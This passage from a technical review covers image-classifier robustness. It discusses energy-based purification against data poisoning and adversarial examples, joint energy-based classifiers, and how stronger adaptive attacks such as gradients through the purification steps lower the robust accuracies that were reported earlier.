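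In *PureEBM*, Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran 150 Langevin steps on every training image and then trained an ordinary classifier on the results. They also use the term mid-run, but for chains of 100 to 1,000 steps. Their EBM's main settings follow the original defense, with 100 steps per update and no rejuvenation.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images. Gradient Matching, a triggerless attack, succeeded in 44 of 100 trials without a defense and in none after purification. Narcissus, a triggered attack, had an average success rate of 44% without a defense and 1.3% after purification. Purification lowered natural accuracy by two to three percentage points.

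A test on a network that trains in seven seconds shows the effect of chain length. The attack is again Narcissus, with one trigger for each of the ten classes:

| Purification steps | Average success | Success of the best trigger | Natural accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 7 s |
| 25 | 10.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 55 s |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 92.4% | 93 s |
| 150 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 91.5% | 245 s |
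| 300 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 90.6% | 478 s |

Fifty steps provide nearly all the protection here, whereas the original defense had almost no robustness at 100. One reason may be that poisons change images mostly in directions where the energy rises steeply, and a chain erases such changes within dozens of steps. This is consistent with Pooladzandi and colleagues' finding that poisoned images had much higher energy than clean ones, while adversarial images in the original work had only marginally higher energy.

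A poisoner is also in a much weaker position than someone attacking a classifier at test time, who can run the purifier, look at the result and adjust the image many times. The poisoner has to fix the images before the defender draws the random noise and trains the network. To account for the defense, the poisoner would have to predict how the sampling will change thousands of images and how those changed images will affect training. The classifier also learns from purified images, which probably helps explain why natural accuracy fell so little.

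Pooladzandi and colleagues used existing poisoning attacks, which target the classifier and don't account for a purifier. These attacks are therefore most comparable to PGD on the classifier alone, which did little harm to the original test-time defense, rather than to the much stronger adaptive attack. Adapting a poisoning attack to the purifier would be hard, but these tests don't show that it is impossible.

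The defender may not have clean images to train the EBM on. Pooladzandi and colleagues trained an EBM on images that all carried a Narcissus pattern. Purification with this model still held the attack's average success rate to 1.4% when they trained the classifier from scratch. When they fine-tuned an existing classifier on a dataset with 2.5% poisoned images, the average was 7.9%, and one trigger worked 40% of the time. An EBM trained only on ImageNet images lowered the average in the fine-tuning test to 1.9%, so a defender who suspects poison would do well to train the purifier on other data.

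*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, and to combinations of EBMs and diffusion models. Purifying training data takes one 150-step chain per image, 1,500 times less sampling than the original defense needs to label one test image. Even so, *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes both EBMs and diffusion models as impractical for large training pipelines. It replaces the chain with a network that compresses each image into a limited set of codes and rebuilds it from them.

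## Joint energy-based classifiers after 2020

JEM had raised hopes that a classifier that also models its images would resist attacks without training on adversarial examples. AutoAttack largely ended those hopes in 2020 by reducing JEM's accuracy at 8/255 to 10% or less. Some later work made joint training more stable, which gave better classifiers and much better generated images but hardly changed robustness. Other work added adversarial examples to joint training, which raised robustness substantially.

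### More stable training

JEM's training regularly diverged. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, noticed that when it did, the sampler produced images with extreme colour values, and that these images badly disrupted the weight updates. They capped the sampler's gradient so that it moves no colour value by more than 0.1 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. This cap limits each step, whereas Du and Mordatch's ball limits the whole chain.

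Yang and Ji also start new chains in JEM++ from random images with the same average colours and correlations as the photographs of one class, instead of the uniform noise used in JEM. These images resemble photographs closely enough for JEM++ to use batch normalization, which JEM had to leave out. With batch normalization, they could train with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, whereas JEM became unstable above 0.0001.

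JEM++ saves time with a shortcut from adversarial training. The image affects the energy only through the network's first layer, so the gradient is the energy's derivative with respect to that layer's output, multiplied by the layer's derivative with respect to the image. Only the first factor needs a full pass through the network, so JEM++ computes it once and reuses it for five small steps. Ten full passes then give 50 steps, and an epoch takes 20 minutes instead of 30.

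Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, made two further changes and called the result SADA-JEM. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after a small shift $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ \log p_{\theta+\epsilon}(x,y).$$

They also stopped training the density on randomly cropped and padded images, because the model had learned to reproduce the cropping and padding. They still used these images for the classification loss.

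| Model | Full passes per chain | Natural accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 20 | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| JEM++ | 5 | 91.1% | 37.9 |
| JEM++ | 10 | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ | 20 | 94.1% | 38.0 |
| SADA-JEM | 5 | 95.5% | 9.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 10 | 96.0% | 11.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 20 | 96.1% | 13.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | None | 96.2% | – |

On CIFAR-10, SADA-JEM almost closes the accuracy gap, although an ordinary classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimization reaches 97.2%. Nearly all of the improvement in FID comes from removing the cropped photographs. The source of the accuracy gain is less clear, because SADA-JEM also used a learning-rate schedule that the less stable variants could not use. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) traced the accuracy gain in a different stabilized version of JEM to the training method rather than the generative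 part.

SADA-JEM's sampler adds no noise, so it is plain gradient descent. Its good FID is weak evidence about the density or about how long chains behave. The images already get worse between 5 and 20 steps.

### Better images, similar robustness

Yang and Ji attacked JEM++ with white-box PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. They found it about as robust as JEM, more robust than an ordinary classifier, and less robust than an adversarially trained one. They reported the results as curves, without robust accuracies for particular perturbation limits.

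Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that SADA-JEM beats JEM's robustness by "a notable margin", but in their results they call the two models' robustness similar. They write that they used BPDA and EOT, but those techniques deal with transformations and randomness in front of a classifier, and the paper describes neither. Against a bare network, both techniques reduce to ordinary PGD, and Yang and colleagues label the curves as PGD.

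If SADA-JEM is only about as robust as JEM, it probably labels no more than about one in ten attacked images correctly at 8/255. Yet its FID is a quarter of JEM's, and its natural accuracy is three points higher. This is fairly strong evidence that producing better images does not by itself make a classifier robust.

The paper's plots show that sharpness-aware minimization makes the energy of fixed photographs change more smoothly as the weights change. This had made the method look promising, but an attacker changes the photograph rather than the weights, and the energy can still change steeply with the photograph when it is flat with respect to the weights.

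Training SADA-JEM with more sampling steps raised its natural accuracy slightly but reduced its robustness significantly. Yang and colleagues explain that longer chains reach images with lower energy, closer to real photographs. Training then raises the energy of those images, which makes the energy steeper around the photographs. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for why JEM, with its 20 steps, gained so little.

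### How an attack step resembles a sampling step

An adversarially trained classifier can generate recognizable images, despite not being trained to model them, if one starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss for a chosen class. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains this by writing the classification loss as a difference of two energies.

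Let $E(x,y) = -f(x)[y]$ be the energy of an image together with a label, and let $U(x)$ be JEM's energy for the image alone. Then

$$L = -\log p(y\,|\,x) = -f(x)[y] + \log\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)[y']} = E(x,y) - U(x).$$

PGD climbs this loss, so it follows the sign of

$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x f(x)[y] + \sum_{y'}p(y'\,|\,x)\,\nabla_x f(x)[y'].$$

A Langevin chain that samples images of class $y$ moves along $+\nabla_x f(x)[y]$, the negative of the first term. A chain that samples images of any class moves along the second term. An attack step therefore moves uphill on $E(x,y)$ and downhill on $U(x)$ at once. Unlike a Langevin step, it adds no noise and stays within the perturbation limit.

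Adversarial training starts from a photograph, moves uphill in energy to find images where $E(x,y)$ is high, and changes the weights to lower it there. EBM training does the opposite, moving downhill to find images where the energy is low and changing the weights to raise it. Zhu and colleagues argue that both make the energy flat and low around real images, and that descending such an energy produces realistic pictures.

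They measured the energies during 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On average, the attacks raised $E(x,y)$ and the weight updates lowered it again, as the argument predicts. The updates changed $U(x)$ by amounts that fluctuated around zero, so adversarial training seems to shape the energy of each class but have little control over the density of the images.

Attacks that only raised $E(x,y)$ also succeeded. Within 8/255, they reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack. Training with random noise also gave a classifier some ability to generate images, but only when the noise was strong. Zhu and colleagues see this noise as a blind form of adversarial training, because a random direction rarely raises the energy much. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model* (Wang, 2022) offers a related energy-based account that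 also covers learning without labels.

### What adversarial training learns about the data

The link between adversarial training and energy-based models is even closer without class labels. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022), first posted in 2020 and for a time called *Analyzing and Improving Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling*, Yin, Li and Rohde trained a network $f$ with a single output. They trained it so that the score $D(x)=\sigma(f(x))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, would be high for real images and low for attacked versions of unrelated images. The attack changes an image to increase $f$, so it resembles a Langevin chain with energy $-f$ and no noise.

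The ideal network has a simple form if the attack is perfect and has no perturbation limit. The attack then moves every unrelated image to a point where $D$ takes its highest value $\alpha$. The quantity that training maximizes becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \log(1-\alpha)\ \le\ \log\alpha + \log(1-\alpha)\ \le\ -\log 4.$$

The first inequality is an equality only if $D=\alpha$ on all real images, and the second only if $\alpha = 1/2$. The best network therefore gives every real image a score of 1/2, however common or rare the image is, and gives nothing else a higher score. It learns the support of the data, meaning the region where real images lie, but not how the density varies within it.

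That would seriously limit long-chain purification. A flat energy could still pull an attacked image back into the region of real images, but it would have no wells there to hold a chain. Unless the classes occupied separate regions, a long noisy chain could wander from one class to another.

Yin and colleagues also compared the weight updates. The adversarially trained network follows the usual EBM update, except that attacked images replace the model's samples and each term has an extra factor:

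$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[(1-\sigma(f))\,\nabla_\theta f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}[\sigma(f)\,\nabla_\theta f].$$

The extra factors may be one reason the method trains stably. A single sample with very high energy could make JEM diverge, but here a sample with $f=-10$ has a weight of only 0.00005, so it hardly affects the update. Yin and colleagues point to another reason, the fixed length of their attack steps. A chain of $K$ steps can move an image by at most $K$ times that length, whereas the distance covered by a Langevin chain grows with the gradient and can change suddenly during training.

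The robustness they report is not comparable with JEM's. Their network has no classes, and they test whether it still recognizes an unrelated image as unrelated after an attack.

### Attacked images can look more probable

Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial images as having high energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* that untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, produce images with lower energy than the originals. The two claims are compatible because they concern different energies.

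Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 8 for cat and 0 for dog, and an attack changes them to 6 and 9. The energy of the image with its correct label, $E(x,\text{cat})$, rises from −8 to −6. The energy of the image alone, $U(x)$, falls from −8.0 to about −9.05, because the dog logit now dominates the sum. The network therefore assigns the attacked image nearly three times the density of the original.

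A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label $t$ by minimizing $E(x,t)-U(x)$, which raising $U(x)$ helps to do. Mirza and colleagues did find higher energies after targeted attacks. Beadini and Masi (2022) had earlier reported attacks strong enough to make the energy larger in magnitude than that of natural images.

The effect of untargeted attacks on $U(x)$ probably explains much of JEM's weakness. The model's generative term raises $U$ only at images where training chains end. Those chains start from noise or from the bank, so they are unlikely to reach a point within 8/255 of a particular cat photograph where the dog logit is too high. PGD searches for such points, and adversarial training corrects the network there.

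A purifier with its own EBM avoids part of this problem, which is consistent with the small rise in energy that Hill and colleagues measured for attacked images.

Mirza and colleagues used the energies to improve adversarial training. They divide training into three phases and place robust overfitting in the last. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Their method weights training images by their energy, and they report that it matched the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and exceeded it on CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet. Mirza's *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025) added an energy-based penalty against both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when training uses one-step attacks. Both methods achieve robustness without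 training the classifier to generate images.

### Which part of the training gives the robustness

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who combined both kinds of training in a method called joint energy adversarial training (JEAT). It minimizes

$$E(x_{\text{adv}},y) - U(\hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a sampled image and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a photograph after a one-step attack within 8/255. With the unmodified photograph in place of $x_{\text{adv}}$, this would be JEM's loss. The first three rows below are their CIFAR-10 results for 20-step PGD within 8/255. The last row repeats the figures for standard adversarial training that Hill and colleagues quoted, also for PGD within 8/255.

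| Model | Generative term | Adversarial examples | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Yes | No | 92.9% | 6.1% |
| Du and Mordatch | Yes | No | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| JEAT | Yes | Yes, one-step | 85.2% | 30.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | No | Yes, several steps | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Replacing photographs with adversarial examples raised robust accuracy by 24 points and lowered natural accuracy by 8. The designs of JEM and JEAT differ in little else, so most of the gain very likely comes from the adversarial examples.

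The generative term's contribution to JEAT is harder to determine. Standard adversarial training omits the term and is 15 points more robust, but it also uses stronger attacks during training. The comparison lacks a network trained on JEAT's one-step attacks without the generative term. Zhu and colleagues used an ordinary adversarially trained classifier to study energies and generated images but left it out of their robustness comparison. Their results give no evidence that the generative term adds robustness when training already includes adversarial examples.

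The 30.6% figure also does not support the abstract's claim of state-of-the-art robustness, since it is well below the 46% that adversarial training had reached in 2017. A reposted abstract of *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* claims 62.04% on CIFAR-10, about twice the figure in the paper's comparison.

Du and Mordatch's model is slightly more robust than JEAT, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. PGD made it mislabel only 29% of the images that it had labelled correctly, compared with 64% for JEAT. But it labelled fewer than half of the unmodified images correctly, and its spectral normalization may account for much of the robustness. Testing a version with the normalization but without the generative training would help separate their effects.

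Others have also combined adversarial training with joint energy-based training. Korst and Asadulaev say in a short workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Improve Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, that adversarial training makes a joint model more stable and robust and improves the images it generates. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) models clean and adversarial images in one energy-based framework, with the aim of balancing accuracy, robustness and image quality.

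Some papers still list adversarial robustness among the reported benefits of joint training, despite the re-tests. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, does so and cites the first JEM paper for the claim.

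## Stronger attacks and what remains of the reported gains, 2021-2026

The long-chain defense's robust accuracy of 54.9% is an upper bound, measured with one kind of adaptive attack, BPDA with EOT. This attack treats the sampling chain as the identity when it computes gradients. A closely related purifier had a robust accuracy of almost 70% against the same kind of attack in 2021. Two groups then attacked that purifier using gradients computed through every purification step, and both measured about 34%.

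### Ten denoising steps instead of 1,500

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, considered chains of more than 1,000 steps too slow to be practical. They replaced the EBM with a score network $s$, which learns the gradient of the log density by removing Gaussian noise from images, much as MALADE's autoencoder had done. Their defense, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every colour value and then takes up to ten steps

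$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\,s(x_{t-1})$$

with no further noise. It chooses each step size $\alpha$ by measuring how quickly the score changes along a tiny trial step. ADP runs the whole procedure ten times and averages the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier.

These steps stop moving the image wherever the score is zero. *PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that such a point may be a saddle of the density, or a false zero caused by errors in the network. Langevin chains are less likely to get stuck there, because fresh noise at every step keeps moving the image.

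Yoon and colleagues added the initial noise because the version without it was vulnerable to attacks that estimate the gradient of the whole procedure. Without the noise, accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, which estimates a gradient from how the loss responds to many random changes to the image. That gap suggests obfuscated gradients. With the noise, accuracy was 69.7% under BPDA and 80.8% under SPSA, so SPSA was no longer the stronger attack. But the noise also interferes with SPSA, which has to compare outputs that vary at random, so the gradients could still have been obfuscated.

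Their list of attacks includes one that uses the gradient of the full procedure, but their table of adaptive results has no row for that attack.

### From 70% to 34%

Croce and colleagues observed that ADP doesn't need BPDA at all. Every step is an ordinary pass through a differentiable network, and there are only ten of them. They attacked ADP with the gradient through all ten steps, leaving out only the calculation of the step sizes, because including it didn't help. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested ADP independently. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 within 8/255:

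| Test | Attack steps | Runs averaged per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, BPDA | 100 | 15 | 69.7% |
| Lee and Kim, BPDA | 100 | 20 | 66.9% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 59.5% |
| Croce and colleagues, gradient through the steps | 10 | 200 | 33.7% |
| Lee and Kim, gradient through the steps | 200 | 20 | 33.5% |

The last two rows agree closely, although the attacks divided their computation very differently. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, even in its version for random defenses, was much weaker than plain PGD with EOT.

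ADP had passed the same checks that Hill and colleagues used to support their 54.9%. Raising the number of BPDA steps from 40 to 100 lowered ADP's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and raising the number of runs per step from 15 to 50 lowered it by 2.4. These checks measured how close BPDA had come to the lowest accuracy it could reach, which still overestimated ADP's robust accuracy by more than 30 points. So the stability of the 54.9% under longer BPDA attacks is weak evidence that it would hold under a different attack.

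ADP's accuracy under BPDA rose with the noise level, from 6% at 0.05 to 41% at 0.1 and 70% at 0.25, then stayed near 70% up to 0.4 while natural accuracy fell. Hill and colleagues had found a similar curve for chain length. One would expect this curve from a purifier that gradually erases an attack, but it appeared here even though BPDA overstated ADP's accuracy by a factor of two.

### Why the identity was a poor substitute

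Neither group explains in detail why BPDA was so much weaker, but the mathematics of denoising suggests a reason. A perfect denoiser for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ returns $r(v) = v + \sigma^2\nabla\log p_\sigma(v)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial v} = I + \sigma^2\nabla^2\log p_\sigma(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x\,|\,v)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The matrix on the right describes how much the clean images that could have produced $v$ differ from one another. A change to the input survives denoising in directions where these images differ a lot and mostly disappears in other directions. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ along some direction, the fraction of the change that survives is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With ADP's noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, this fraction is 59% for $s = 0.3$ and 0.6% for $s = 0.02$.

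BPDA's identity approximation assumes that the whole perturbation survives the denoiser. Suppose the classifier's gradient is three times as large along a narrow direction as along a broad one. An attacker who follows this gradient puts most of an $\ell_2$ budget into the narrow direction, where the denoiser removes almost all of it. An attacker who differentiates through the denoiser puts nearly everything into the broad direction and changes the loss almost three times as much. Taking more BPDA steps doesn't help, because each step divides the budget the same way.

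A long Langevin chain should have the same problem in a stronger form. In the toy wells used earlier, 1,500 steps leave 43% of a displacement in a well of width 0.3 and almost none in one of width 0.05. The identity describes such a chain poorly too, so there is reason to expect that better gradients would lower the 54.9%.

How far they would lower it is hard to predict. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with gradients through the purification steps for several defenses. DiffPure and GDMP add noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model, and the last row is Lee and Kim's own variant with several rounds of this:

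| Purifier | BPDA | Gradient through the steps | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% | 50% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% | 42% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% | 68% |
| Lee and Kim's variant | 88.4% | 55.8% | 37% |

If the long-chain defense lost a similar share, its robust accuracy would be between 17% and 35%. These other purifiers may be a poor guide, though, because BPDA seems to work better against the long chains. It lowered the long-chain defense's accuracy 24 points further than an attack on the classifier alone did, but lowered ADP's only about 10 points further. So the original 54.9% may be a tighter upper bound than ADP's 69.7% was.

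### How much of an attack noise can hide

Hill and colleagues argue that long sampling erases the attack. If so, even a perfect gradient cannot help the attacker. To make this precise, let $P_x$ and $P_{x'}$ be the distributions of the purified image when the chain starts from the original image $x$ and from the attacked image $x'$. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the defense averages class probabilities, the attack cannot change any of these averages by more than this distance, however $x'$ was found. Each further sampling step either reduces the distance or leaves it unchanged.

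For images that differ by $d$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a distance of

$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yoon and colleagues argue that their noise makes the attack negligible, and for a single colour value it is eight times as large as the 8/255 limit. But a full attack on all 3,072 values has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, or seven standard deviations of the noise along its own direction. The total variation distance is then 0.9995. The noise hides almost nothing of such an attack, so the protection has to come from the denoising steps.

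Random noise also allows a guarantee against every possible attack, which Yoon and colleagues calculated for ADP. If the most likely class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the majority label. With two classes and noise of 0.25, a guarantee for $R=0.5$ requires $p_A$ to be about 97.7%, which is realistic. A guarantee for $R=1.74$ would require $p_A$ to fall short of certainty by less than two parts in a trillion. ADP was indeed far more robust to the smaller attack. With gradients through its steps, Lee and Kim measured 73.3% at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, compared with 33.5% at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

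The same formula applies to the toy Langevin chains. After 1,500 steps with no well, a full attack is still 4.5 times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise, so the distance is 0.975. In a well of width 0.3, the ratio is 2.8 and the distance is 0.84. The chain erases the attack almost completely only in narrow wells. If the model's wells are broad in many directions, 1,500 steps may leave plenty for an attacker to exploit.

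Longer chains could hide more of an attack, but they also make different photographs harder to tell apart. Yoon and colleagues set their noise to 0.25, the median distance between images divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, so two typical CIFAR-10 images are about 14 apart, eight times the size of a full attack. After about 4,400 steps in the well of width 0.3, the attack has shrunk to half a standard deviation and the difference between the two images to four. Someone who knew both possible starting points and saw one purified image could then identify its starting point about 60% of the time if the choice were between an original and its attacked version, barely better than chance, and 98% of the time if it were between the two photographs.

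In principle, noise can therefore erase an attack of size 8/255 and still keep photographs distinct. It is less certain to preserve their labels, because the features that separate a cat from a dog may be much smaller than the distance between two random photographs. A naturally trained classifier may also need far more than the minimum information required to recognize the image.

### Chaos and the attacker's gradient

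Hill and colleagues give a second reason for the defense's strength, different from erasure. They write that "informative attack gradients cannot be generated through chaotic transformation", because the chain magnifies the small changes between one BPDA step and the next. They also suggest other chaotic transformations as possible defenses.

Athalye and his co-authors had warned against relying on this property, because it makes adversarial images harder to find but does not eliminate them. Hill and colleagues' own results also contradict the literal claim, since BPDA lowered accuracy much more than the attack on the classifier alone.

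The averaged classifier is smooth even though individual Langevin chains are chaotic. With the usual noise of 0.01, the first step limits the rate of change of the average class probabilities to about 40 per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. Later steps cannot raise this limit because they cannot increase the total variation distance between the distributions of chains started from two different images. But the derivative of a single chain can grow exponentially, so an attacker has to average many such derivatives to recover the smaller gradient of the averaged classifier.

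The difficulty of using the exact gradient depends on the Lyapunov exponent. At 0.001 per step, a tiny change grows 4.5-fold over 1,500 steps, and averaging over perhaps 20 times as many chains would compensate. At 0.01 per step, it grows by a factor of about three million, and no realistic amount of averaging would be enough. Hill and colleagues set their sampler just above the transition to chaos, which suggests a small exponent, so the exact gradient may be more useful than their argument implies.

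Labelling one image with 150 chains takes about as much computation as 7,500 PGD steps against the undefended classifier, and Hill and colleagues note that this is an obstacle to attackers too. Croce and colleagues think that slow defenses might eventually benefit from this if the defender's extra computation forces even more on the attacker. That would support a claim about how much computation an attack requires, but not about robust accuracy.

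### Differentiating 1,500 steps

Across 1,500 steps, the end-to-end gradient is likely to vanish in some directions and explode in others. Lee and Kim found signs of this problem even in much shorter procedures. When the defense repeated its purification three or five times, the strongest attacks used gradients through only two or three repetitions. At one noise level, including more denoising steps in the gradient also weakened the attack.

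Memory was the other obstacle, because Lee and Kim could differentiate through at most 20 denoising steps of their diffusion model on a 40-gigabyte graphics card. DiffPure's evaluation had avoided this problem with an adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, without storing the intermediate images. However, the adjoint method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. For a version of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising, robust accuracy was 70.5% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 36.0% when it used ordinary backpropagation.

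The adjoint method would work poorly on a Langevin chain if it had to reconstruct earlier images from the last one. An energy well that shrinks small differences by 5% per step enlarges them by slightly more than 5% when the step is reversed. Over 300 backward steps, this multiplies an error by almost five million, so single-precision rounding errors would become comparable in size to the pixel values.

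The attacker can avoid this error, using little memory, by storing the image after every step and recomputing the rest with the same random noise. The time is also manageable. The attack that Croce and colleagues used on ADP ran 2,000 purifications per image. At the speed that Hill and colleagues reported, and allowing four times as long for the backward pass, the same attack on 1,500-step chains would take about 17 minutes per image, or 12 days for 1,000 images on one consumer graphics card. That is less than half the 30 days that Hill and colleagues' longest BPDA test required.

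### Shorter chains in the attack

An attacker can also run the real defense forward but take gradients from a shorter copy. DiffPure removes its noise in about 100 steps, and Lee and Kim attacked it with copies that remove the same noise in fewer, larger ones:

| Gradient | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| 4-step copy | 62.9% |
| 10-step copy | 50.1% |
| 20-step copy | 46.8% |

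Even the crude four-step copy gave a better attack than the adjoint method. Croce and colleagues had similar success against a defense that takes 20 gradient steps. Images made against a 5-step version lowered the full defense's accuracy to 61.1%, while images made against the classifier alone left it at 65.9%. The classifier was 63.0% robust without the defense, so adding the defense slightly reduced its robustness.

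Langevin chains can be shortened in the same way, within limits. Doubling the step size $\tau$ to 0.02 reduces the number of steps from 1,500 to 375. Along the narrowest directions that training allows, this would raise the spread of the images only from about 0.021 to 0.023. A step size of 0.04 would need 94 steps, but the chain then begins to overshoot and becomes unstable.

Larger steps save time and memory but don't prevent exploding gradients, because the growth depends on the total sampling time, not the number of steps. Stopping the copy early would reduce the growth. The gradient would then be for a less purified image, but it might still be a better guide than the identity.

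### Attacks that go around the chain

Croce and colleagues used another method that needs no derivative of the sampler. They averaged the classifier's gradients at the intermediate images to push the whole path towards a wrong label, whereas identity BPDA uses only the gradient at the final purified image. Against a defense that purifies images with a self-supervised task, this attack reduced accuracy from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%.

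Extending the attack on the long-chain defense this way would take little extra computation. One PGD step against the classifier takes about as long as 30 Langevin steps, so computing a gradient every 100 Langevin steps would lengthen the attack by less than a third. But early images in the chain still contain most of the attack, so their gradients might be of little use in predicting what survives to the end.

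Croce and colleagues also recommend transferring adversarial images from other classifiers. The transfer test in *Stochastic Security* used images made against the undefended classifier, and 1,500 Langevin steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Images made against an adversarially trained network would be a harder test, because fooling such a network usually requires changing larger, more visible features, and those changes are the most likely to survive sampling.

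Attacks that only query the defense can expose some kinds of obfuscation. For example, one defense inflates the classifier's confidence, and an attack with 10,000 queries per image reduced its accuracy from 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the undefended classifier's. Query attacks have worked poorly against random purifiers. Square Attack left the accuracy of Lee and Kim's own defense at 89.4%, less than a percentage point below its natural accuracy, although PGD with EOT reduced it to 55.8%. Resisting a query attack would therefore be weak evidence that the long-chain defense is robust.

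Fixing the random seed, so that an attacker knows the noise in every chain, can help show why a defense is robust. If the attacker then succeeds much more often, the defense relies heavily on unpredictability. If the success rate barely changes, the robustness more likely comes from the energy function, or from gradients that are useless to the attacker even without randomness. For one randomized defense that Croce and colleagues tested, fixing the seed lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

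### The long-chain defense against current standards

None of these results directly tests the long-chain defense. Croce and colleagues include it in an index of related methods but did not attack it, and Lee and Kim repeat the 54.9% in a table of BPDA results. The 56.7% reported for mid-run training in 2022 also comes from BPDA. Du's full-gradient attacks exposed limits of EBM purification, which gives some direct support for expecting a lower figure.

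Even if the 54.9% were exact, other defenses have overtaken it. Lee and Kim's comparison from 2023 gives the following figures for CIFAR-10 within 8/255:

| Defense | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, same classifier design | 87.5% | 63.4% | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training, larger classifier and extra data | 92.2% | 66.6% | AutoAttack |
| Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | PGD with EOT |
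| ADP | 85.7% | 33.5% | PGD with EOT |
| Langevin purification | 84.1% | 54.9% | BPDA with EOT |

By 2023, an adversarially trained network of the same design was at least 8 points more robust and 3 points more accurate on unmodified images, and it labelled each image in a single pass.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes random defenses and those that optimize during inference because its standard attacks are unreliable against them (Croce et al.). A Langevin purifier is random by design, so RobustBench cannot settle the comparison, and the purifier would need its own evaluation.

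Lee and Kim combined the two approaches by putting a diffusion purifier in front of adversarially trained classifiers, which lowered their robust accuracy. One classifier's accuracy under PGD fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with moderate noise and 53.0% with more. The TRADES network's fell from 55.3% to 54.0% and 51.5%. Purification probably hurt these classifiers more by removing detail from the images than it helped by weakening attacks they could already resist.
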